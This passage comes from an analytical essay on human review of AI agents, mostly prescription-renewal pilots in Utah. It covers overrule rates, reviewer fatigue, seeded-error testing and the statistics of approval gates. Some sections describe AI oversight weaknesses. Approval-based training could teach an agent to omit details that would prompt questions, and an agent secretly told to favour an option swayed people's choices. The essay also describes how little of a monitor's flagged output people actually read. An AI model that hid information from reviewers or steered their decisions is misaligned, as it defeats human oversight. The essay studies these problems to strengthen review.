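The Utah physician who approves lisinopril for a patient with high potassium is in a similar position. The patient typed that the last blood test was fine, and that answer supports the recommendation. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that putting a human in the loop depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

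### What an overrule rate can tell us

Most organisations never plant errors, and what they have instead is a record of how often reviewers overrule the agent. Critics often take a very low figure as proof of rubber-stamping. It isn't, as these invented reviewers of 1,000 recommendations each illustrate:

| | Agent's errors | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | Overrule rate | Errors that get through |
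|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good agent | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Careless reviewer, poor agent | 100 | 8 | 2 | 1% | 92 |
| Confused reviewer, good agent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 10 |

The overrule rate is just 100% minus the agreement rate, so it can't tell these reviewers apart either.

The overrule rate also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Utah's agent escalates 28% of requests before making any recommendation. If those are the difficult ones, physicians have less to object to in the rest and will overrule the agent less often, even if they read just as carefully. Rejection rates can also vary greatly with what reviewers are asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests.

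Utah's own results are some of the more informative figures from real work because a second physician checked the recommendations that the first had held back. The first physician held back nine of every 100, so these physicians weren't approving everything unread. The second would have let about six of those nine go ahead. If both were right about the other three, review stopped three bad renewals per 100 recommendations. But nobody rechecked the 91 that the first physician approved, so any errors among them remain undetected.

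An overrule rate is much more useful once someone has independently measured the agent's error rate. Suppose a panel with full medical records finds that 5% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, while its reviewers overrule only 1%. Even if every overrule was justified, the reviewers caught only a fifth of the errors. An overrule rate that far below the error rate would be good evidence that review was failing, whether because reviewers were inattentive or because they lacked the necessary information. A high overrule rate would still need checking, since the reviewers might be rejecting correct recommendations.

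### Expert and AI together, or the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether an expert and an AI system together must outperform either one alone, as many people assume. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54.

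In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

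In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in approval before action. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. But results varied greatly between experiments, many of which used online workers or students with no special expertise. Most of the experiments predate the language models behind today's agents.

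Later trials with physicians had mostly similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those physicians scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

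One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's, listed where they disagreed and commented on both (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). They tested it with 70 clinicians on the same written cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone averaged 87%. That lead wasn't statistically significant, but a trial this size can't rule out a gap of a few points in either direction.

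With a better design, clinicians gained most of the benefit that physicians in the 2024 trial had missed. The design also reduced the number of very poor scores, which may matter more to patients than the average. But there was no sign that the clinicians added to the AI's accuracy. When clinicians gave their own opinion first, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12.

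The dermatology study had a similar result. By the paper's counts, the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians who had its help. Reviews of the wider literature are less definite. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible trials and studies of language models, and could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with either great harm or great benefit.

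These studies also complicate the advice that physicians should decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The analysis of 52 studies found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored about nine points higher on the diagnosis and next steps. This would happen if the AI is usually right and people lean towards whatever they read first, but the same tendency would lower scores when the AI is wrong. An organisation running a validation period may therefore have to give up some accuracy to learn what its experts would have decided independently.

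The clinician's opinion also influences the AI. When the AI received that opinion first, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it worked without the opinion. If Utah's agent could see what the physician thought before making its recommendation, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the agent was right.

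### When a reviewer improves the result

Review makes the final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer rescues more cases than they spoil. As before, *e* is the agent's error rate and *f* the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Let *c* be the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer turns into right answers, which is usually a little lower than the detection rate because noticing a mistake isn't the same as fixing it. Review then raises accuracy when

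*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

In the dermatology study, the physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 wrong answers. They also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 (10%) of the 644 cases where the AI was right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake. Because they corrected only a third of the AI's errors, they would have had to keep that 10% below 5% to match the accuracy of the AI on its own.

As agents improve, it gets harder for reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. If an agent errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer corrects a third of those errors, review lowers accuracy once the reviewer wrongly changes more than about one correct recommendation in 300. Very few experts are that consistent, even with each other. The AI systems in these trials were also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so a physician today would often be less accurate relative to the agent than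 these comparisons suggest.

An expert who is less accurate than the agent can still be worth having, however, if they can pause a decision and ask a question. Physicians who review renewals in Utah can do this, whereas in most of the trials the physician gave a final answer of their own. A needless question delays the tablets, while a bad renewal might put someone in hospital. Suppose a bad renewal does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay. With the same 1% error rate, a physician who stopped a third of the bad renewals could hold up nearly 7% of the good ones and still do more good than harm. By the second physician's judgement, Utah's reviewers hold up about six in a hundred unnecessarily. The factor of 20 is made up, and it would be much lower for a patient about to run out of a drug that is dangerous to stop.

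The trials also put experts at an important disadvantage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most give the physician and the AI the same written case. The physician therefore has no chance to notice something the AI was never told, so none of these experiments tests the licensing board's main argument. They are fairly close to the first phase of Utah's plan, though, in which the reviewer has little beyond the patient's typed answers.

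A reviewer with no extra information can still help if they can tell the agent's good advice from its bad. The dermatologists did this very well when the AI's sources plainly failed to support its answer, and the bird-watchers did it well because they knew birds. Specialists don't necessarily benefit from the advice themselves. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Less experienced physicians have more to gain from the agent's advice but are the least able to tell when it's wrong, so they are a poor choice of reviewer.

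Extra information is probably the more durable advantage, because it doesn't require the expert to reason better than the agent. A physician who sees the high potassium result in the patient's chart will stop the lisinopril renewal, however well the agent reasons, as long as the agent can't see the result. August AI's agent has better links to patients' health records and may be able to see it, in which case its reviewers would need some other information that the agent lacks.

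## Can rubber-stamping be prevented or measured?

The reviewers in those studies missed many errors within an hour or two of starting. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that people who oversee AI agents for a long time will get worse at it, because the job weakens the abilities it requires. A good reviewer knows the subject, keeps track of what the agent is doing and is willing to doubt a confident answer. Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets little practice at any of this, and even less as the agent improves.

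They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agent worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Suppose a renewal agent can write either "potassium normal" or "patient remembers a normal potassium test". A tired physician will approve the shorter version more readily, so training on approvals would teach the agent to leave out the detail that might have prompted a question.

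Much of this argument dates from 1983, when Bainbridge made it about factory operators, but the evidence about agents is newer and more limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other AI tools, interviews with developers and users' own accounts, and they call for studies of how the decline develops in real workplaces. The decline probably depends on how much of a person's work the agent takes over. A Utah physician who reviews renewals for an hour and then sees patients all afternoon still practises medicine, whereas a programmer who delegates all day may write very little code.

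### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes for both developers and employers. Developers can ask reviewers to record their own view first, ask them a pointed question before a risky approval, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. They can also group related actions for reviewers to judge together, and leave checks that need no judgement to software. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving. An advantage of breaks and rotation is that they don't rely on people noticing their own fatigue.

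Some critics argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. Agents are also changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no screen design eliminates fatigue during a long session.

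A third objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will not need oversight. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on people's preferences depends on people's judgement, which overuse erodes. This answers the claim that agents will become perfect, but not the more modest claim that an agent may already make fewer mistakes than its reviewer would introduce, which some of the medical trials support. For such a task, the remedies are worth adopting only if they make reviewers much better.

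### Judging first, and judging twice

Before seeing the agent's recommendation, the physician could record "renew", "don't renew" or "need more information". Comparing these entries with the final decisions would show how often the physician changed their mind after seeing the recommendation.

Hiding the agent's recommendation from physicians in Utah would require a change to the queue. The agent sends physicians the renewals it recommends and passes on its escalations separately, so a physician who knows which queue a case came from also knows what the agent recommended. The company would have to mix the escalated cases in with the recommended renewals, without labels.

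Deciding first doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI afterwards. The dermatologists described earlier answered alone first, but abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The main benefit of deciding first is therefore better evidence about the agent, and the main drawback is the time it takes. If an independent judgement takes four minutes and a quick confirmation takes one, reviewing 100 cases independently takes 400 minutes. Reviewing a random ten independently and confirming the rest takes 130 minutes and still gives an unbiased sample.

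A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed if they work separately. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes this practice for firearms evidence at a crime laboratory in Houston. Normally, the examiner who checks a colleague's comparison of bullets can read the colleague's notes and conclusion. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides both. The examiners discuss their results only after a manager has looked at them.

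A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors. If each catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64% when their misses are unrelated, but still only 40% when they miss the same ones. For the lisinopril patient, giving the second physician the chart would help more than asking for a second opinion on the same answers.

Two reviewers take twice as much time as one and stop more good recommendations. If each holds up six sound renewals in 100 and either can stop a case, together they will hold up nearly 12, unless they tend to object to the same ones. Replacing the second reviewer with another AI model would take less staff time. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found that different language models tend to catch different errors in research papers, though there may be some kinds that all of them miss.

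### Limits on caseload and shifts

Managers can cap the number of cases per hour, enforce breaks and divide long shifts between several people. There is no well-supported limit for a job like reviewing renewals, but an employer could find its own by measuring how many known errors reviewers catch in each hour of a shift and ending the shift when that number drops.

If reviewers' caseloads are capped, cases wait or the employer hires more reviewers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people who must review large amounts of AI-written research quickly will be less likely to notice its mistakes. A cap protects reviewers from this pressure only if management accepts the delay, which is hardest in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at an AI company whose staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At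 that rate, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. Staff could presumably work faster in a crisis, but they would then read less carefully.

Rotation, in which physicians handle every tenth renewal without the agent, is easier to justify because it both keeps them in practice and shows what happens without AI.

### Clearer displays of the agent's work

Agents often produce a trace, a step-by-step record of what they did, which is usually long and dull. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on these traces in three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's system for supervising a web-browsing agent.

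In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands and checked its work using the ordinary trace. One errand was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. Three of those participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

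The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of requirements for the answer followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart presented the process most prominently.

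The researchers then built an interface around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out what happened with the wrong answers alone:

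| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when missed | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence when caught (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of errors as before. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers they no longer rejected. They found errors about 40 seconds faster, but were much more confident when they were wrong. The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and even the time saved could be due to chance. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

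The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met got a tick. A tick beside "recent blood test" on a renewal screen would have the same fault. The note "Patient's recollection; no laboratory result seen" would be more useful, and participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. Anyone who redesigns a display should test whether it helps people catch more errors, because people may well prefer it and feel more certain even if it doesn't.

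### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

If reviewers have to explain only their refusals, accepting is always less work. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive to accept. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the lisinopril renewal, an honest answer would be that it rests on the patient's memory of a normal potassium test, and writing that down might lead the physician to ask for the result.

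Requiring a written reason does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. In the second and third display studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain every answer, and people still accepted wrong ones, with explanations such as that the steps seemed logical. These studies had no comparison group that answered without giving reasons, so the requirement may have helped somewhat. A specific question would probably help more than an empty text box, where a hurried reviewer can paste "looks fine" every time.

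Explaining 1,000 approvals would also take reviewers over eight hours, at 30 seconds each. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, so many reviewers would probably switch the questions off if their organisation let them. The organisation can limit the burden by asking only about risky drugs or irreversible actions. Written reasons are also useful after something has gone wrong, because they show what the reviewer believed.

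### Why the convenient measures are weak

The approval rate can't show an employer whether any of these remedies worked, because a careful reviewer of a good agent and a careless reviewer of a poor one can have the same rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes over time, such as reviewers disagreeing less as a shift goes on. But reviewers may also disagree less because the agent has improved or because later cases are easier.

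Time per case has a similar problem. If reviews get shorter, or don't get longer when cases are more complicated, reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may have learned where to look. In the third display study, people spent almost as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught. If a manager sets a minimum time, reviewers can leave the file open and do something else. Only extreme times are really informative, such as when someone approves a two-page file in three seconds and so can't have read it.

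Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of whether they catch errors. Participants using the new display were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they caught one, and the programmers in the earlier coding study were usually confident about code that still contained a bug.

Mitchell and colleagues propose another signal, whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. This is closer to what a good reviewer does, but reviewers who know that managers count their questions can ask pointless ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers may later use to judge performance.

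### Measuring with seeded errors

The more direct method is to plant errors, as the earlier studies did, but among real cases. These errors are hard to make well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* defined 62 categories of error and inserted 100 errors into ten papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Making better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

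Hand-made errors may also be the wrong kind for testing reviewers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents make different mistakes from people, and that training on human feedback makes agents' work look right to human judges. The best errors to test with are therefore mistakes the agent has actually made.

The tester must also decide what it would mean if the physician missed a problem. Suppose an invented patient takes lisinopril and mentions a potassium supplement, and the agent recommends renewal without comment. A physician who reads the answers can catch this, because the combination can push potassium too high. If the invented patient instead misremembers a blood test, the physician needs the chart to catch the error, so missing it isn't evidence of carelessness.

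Houston's laboratory made its test cases look like ordinary ones. A separate quality department studied the packaging and wording of real submissions. It invented names and birth dates, chose real addresses from online maps and obtained case numbers from the police department's system. The evidence arrived through the police property room with a request in a real officer's name. Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory submitted 973 such cases between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognised 51 of them as tests.

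Test cases without errors matter too. When US federal agencies test their employees for drugs, at least 3% of the samples they send to laboratories must be blind samples, and about three-quarters of those must contain no drugs, according to *Subpart J Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency*. If every fake patient had a dangerous prescription, a physician who recognised a fake patient would know to reject the prescription.

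The detection rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, but a rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer found the actual problem. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested experts reviewing an agent-written paper by asking them to locate and explain each error. Under this rule, a physician gets no credit for stopping the lisinopril renewal over a misspelled name.

Small tests give only rough figures. A reviewer who catches eight of 20 seeded errors has a detection rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. An organisation would need almost 6,700 cases to place 200 seeded errors if they made up 3% of the caseload. Each of Doctronic's drug groups needs 250 prescriptions to leave the first phase, which at that rate would include only seven or eight seeded errors. Pooling results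 across reviewers and drugs gives a more precise average, but it can hide one careless reviewer.

Someone also has to remove the seeded cases before they do harm. If the physician approves the invented renewal, it must not reach a pharmacy or count towards the agent's agreement rate.

### Reviewers who suspect a test

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener should spot it and call for a search. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that managers check the results monthly and send screeners who score below a target for more training. The images also keep screeners alert and give them practice with weapons they rarely see. But the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, could not supply scores for every airport,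 so the auditors could not describe national trends. TSA has since followed their recommendation to collect complete results.

The TSA also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons, but the results can be too good if screeners suspect a test. In 2015, an outside contractor repeated local airport staff's tests, and screeners did worse. The TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably been too good, partly because local staff struggled to keep the tests secret. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, published in 2019, reports that at one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised the test because officials always used the same bag. Even after reforms, visiting teams from headquarters found lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers did.

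Laboratories also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how they may analyse a known test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a real sample once. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which US crime laboratories made more false alarms and more misses on samples they didn't know were tests.

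For this reason, the proficiency-testing samples that US clinical laboratories must process are a weaker precedent than they seem. *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* requires the usual staff to test these samples along with patients' samples, using the same methods. But the person who tests a sample also signs a statement about how they handled it, so they evidently know which samples are tests, even though they don't know the right answers.

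Suspicion may help patients, because physicians who know that any renewal might be a test, but can't tell which, may read all of them more carefully. The measured rate is misleading if reviewers can pick out the tests, or if the tests later stop. Seeding also makes errors more common, which probably makes reviewers look harder. If an agent errs in 1% of cases and seeded errors add another 3%, reviewers see about four times as many errors as they otherwise would.

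Punishing reviewers for missed errors encourages them to reject anything doubtful, because that is safest for them. Employers should therefore count needless rejections too. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed error by giving the reviewer a break, a change of task or retraining.

### Testing the reviewers at AI companies

AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted flaws, but Pistillo and colleagues say that no company has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who act on the monitors' alerts. OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and publishing the share that neither monitors nor people catch.

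Companies would have to decide how to count a planted flaw that a monitor flags but nobody reads. At Anthropic, people read so few of the flagged transcripts that counting every flag as a success could give an excellent score even if people saw almost none of the planted flaws. To measure how well human reviewers catch flaws, a company would need to plant some directly in the small set of transcripts they read.

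Pistillo and colleagues also want to test the executives and committees who approve major decisions, such as releasing a model. A company would slip in flawed proposals from its agents and report how many the approvers overrode. They cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly told people's AI agent to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That suggests the agent had considerable influence, though how much depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

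This part of the proposal would be the hardest to carry out. A company makes few such decisions each year, so it could plant only a handful of bad proposals, and executives would soon suspect any that looked odd. A convincing fake would need supporting test results and days of senior people's time. Companies could start with the routine approvals that lead up to a release. These are frequent enough to yield a usable detection rate.

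## How much evidence justifies less review?

An organisation that knows how many errors its reviewers catch can work out what to conclude from a record of reviewed cases. Utah lets Nolla's acne agent prescribe before review after 100 patients if it meets the other conditions, and the state's renewal pilots use 250 cases. Even after a perfect run of either length, an agent could still make a good many errors.

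### What a clean record rules out

If an agent errs in a share *e* of its cases, and the cases are independent, so that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance that it gets *n* cases in a row right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% error rate would get 250 cases in a row right about 8% of the time, and one with a 1.2% error rate would do so about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, so after 250 cases without a mistake they would say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is at most 1.2%.

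For any number of cases *n*, that limit is the error rate *e* at which (1 − *e*)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* when *e* is small, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
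| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. The rule uses 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels. A state that wanted 99% confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6, and 250 cases without an error would then rule out only error rates above 1.8%.

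Many of the harms that worry doctors are too rare to show up reliably in a few hundred cases. If one renewal in 1,000 puts someone in hospital, there is a 78% chance that 250 renewals will include no such case. The company could pass the gate, expand to 100,000 renewals a year and put about 100 people in hospital each year.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the same rule works for subgroups, which is a good reason for Utah's decision to count each of Doctronic's drug groups separately. Under the old requirement, 250 prescriptions spread evenly over nine groups would have given each group about 28, enough to rule out only error rates above 10%. Each group now needs 250 prescriptions.

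But the same problem can occur within a group. In the drug list attached to the original agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy put aspirin in the same group as the blood thinner rivaroxaban. If 240 of the 250 renewals were for aspirin and ten were for rivaroxaban, a clean record would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26% for rivaroxaban. Assessing nine groups separately also gives a mediocre agent nine chances to pass by luck. If its error rate were 1.2% in every group, there would be a 37% chance that at least one group had a clean record.

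The cases may not be independent either. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. A patient who misremembers a blood test may cause the same mistake in each one. If 100 patients accounted for 250 prescriptions and each patient's renewals were either all correct or all wrong, the state would have seen only 100 independent cases, and the bound would be 3% again. The original agreement avoided this problem by counting patients, but the new rule counts prescriptions.

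### Ninety-five agreements in a hundred

Nolla doesn't need a perfect record. It needs at least 95% agreement, and 95 agreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate, the one that would emerge over very many similar cases, of anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A gate at 95% will therefore let some weaker agents through and stop some better ones:

| True agreement rate | Chance of scoring at least 95% in 100 cases | Chance in 500 cases |
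|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 4% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% |
| 97% | 92% | 99% |

With 100 cases, an agent with a true agreement rate of 93% has almost a one in three chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the state would have to require 99 agreements in the first 100 cases, or 484 in the first 500.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set Legion's gate for psychiatric renewals at more than 98% agreement in 250 requests, which is much harder to pass by luck. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass 13% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 99% would pass 89% of the time, so the state would hold back a very good agent about once in nine attempts. That may be acceptable for antidepressants, since the company can collect more cases and try again.

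### Errors that nobody notices

All of this assumes that reviewers notice every error, but in the experiments they missed most of them. If the agent errs in 2% of cases and reviewers notice 40% of its errors, then in 250 cases it will make five errors on average, and reviewers will notice two. The 40% is illustrative, though it is close to the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed. There is a 13% chance that reviewers will notice none of the errors, which would give the agent a clean record despite its 2% error rate.

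To correct for this, write *d* for the detection rate. Reviewers notice errors at a rate of *ed*, and when they have noticed none in *n* cases, it is this rate that is below 3/*n*. The upper bound on the error rate itself is therefore

3/(*nd*)

With 250 cases and a detection rate of 40%, the bound rises from 1.2% to about 3%. Lowering it to 1.2% again would take 625 cases. If reviewers noticed two errors, the best estimate of the agent's error rate would be the correct 2%, but the data would also be compatible with a rate of about 6%.

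The detection rate, *d*, is also uncertain. If a test with 20 seeded errors puts the rate between 22% and 61%, the upper bound is between 2% and 5.5%. A cautious organisation would use the higher figure. If reviewers approve everything unread, *d* is zero and there is no upper bound, however many cases they approve.

Reviewers can also do well on other errors but miss every error of one kind, such as the lisinopril patient's misremembered potassium test. A quarter of a million approvals would be no better evidence about that kind of error than 250. To find such errors, the state would need to compare a sample of renewals with patients' laboratory results.

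Researchers who study the side effects of treatments face the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Length of follow-up matters in Utah too, because a wrong renewal can take months to hurt someone.

### How the counting rule can decide a gate

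Doctronic's agent would fail a 95% gate like Nolla's if only the first physician's approval counted (91%), but pass if approval from either of two physicians was enough (97%). A stricter count would also include the cases the agent escalated. Physicians thought 69% of those escalations were right, which would bring the overall rate down to about 85%. Doctronic's agreement with the state calls for separate rates for acceptances and denials, which at least prevents the company from blending them.

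The 97% deserves suspicion because of how the cases reached the second physician. If the first physician accepts a share *a* of recommendations, and the second accepts a share *b* of those the first held back, the combined figure is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*

This cannot be lower than *a*. In Doctronic's results, *b* was about two thirds. With the same *b*, an agent that first physicians agreed with 85% of the time would reach 95%. Laboratories once made a similar mistake when they evaluated new diagnostic tests by re-examining only the samples on which two tests disagreed. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, and it tends to overstate the new test's accuracy.

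The remedy is to send the second physician a random share of the agreements too, mixed in with the disagreements and without labels. Suppose the first physician accepts 910 of 1,000 recommendations and holds back 90. The second physician gets all 90 and a random 91 of the 910. They accept 60 of the 90, as in Utah, but object to four of the 91. Scaling those four up to the whole 910 gives about 40 objections:

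| | Second physician accepts | Second physician holds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 870 | 40 | 910 |
| First physician holds back | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, agreement is 97% if either physician's approval is enough and 87% if both must approve. The agent agrees with the first physician 91% of the time and with the second 93%, while the two physicians agree with each other 90% of the time. The agent therefore agrees with each physician about as often as they agree with each other.

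That is what the State of Utah told the medical board about Doctronic, though its slides don't show how often the physicians agreed with each other. Under the state's current rules, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should publish a quarterly report that compares the agent's disagreement rate with a measured rate of disagreement between humans and gives the results that led to each change of phase. Companies can't measure the human rate properly by rechecking only disagreements.

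The sample of agreements also has to be large enough. Four objections in 91 cases could reflect a true rate from about 1% to 11%, so the second physician might object to as few as ten of the 910 cases or as many as 100. The 870 cases that both physicians accept can still include errors that neither had the information to see.

### When experts disagree with each other

Physicians mostly agree on whether to renew a lisinopril prescription, but in other work experts often disagree, and then agreement with one expert is much weaker evidence. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied an extreme case, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up the right answer, because even finishing a project may not show whether it was the best use of the time. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig was a fellow there. They think it may become necessary to automate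 such research, so it matters whether models can judge it.

Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only post-discussion scores from researchers who felt strongly confident. When they also kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, 92 pairs remained, and estimated agreement was 77%.

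The best AI model agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have been little better than chance or not much worse than the researchers.

These figures limit how well any agreement gate could work in this field. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each researcher independently finds it 87% of the time. Two researchers will then agree 77% of the time, and an agent that is always right will agree with either of them only 87% of the time, so it would almost certainly fail a gate that requires 95% agreement. An agent that had learned to copy the researchers' shared mistakes could score higher.

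An organisation in this position can improve its reference standard before it tests the agent. Some disagreements in TASTE arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, and discussion resolved those. But if the organisation drops the pairs that experts are unsure about, the agent isn't tested on hard cases. If it will face such cases in use, the organisation has to either have a person keep reviewing them or wait for real results.

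### Evidence that doesn't come from reviewers

Shadow running prevents physicians from going along with the agent's recommendation. The agent can also work through thousands of old cases in a few days, including rare ones that might not come up in a year of a pilot. Someone still has to judge who was right when the physician and the agent differ. In old cases, the agent also can't ask the patient follow-up questions, which is much of its job in Utah.

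The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. In Doctronic's comparison with clinicians on 500 telehealth visits, treatment plans matched much more often than diagnoses. Two doctors can disagree about whether a cough is viral or allergic but still both recommend rest and fluids. Doctronic also reported no clinical hallucinations, which are medical claims the system made up. By the rule of three, zero cases in 500 visits puts the rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence, assuming someone would have noticed every case.

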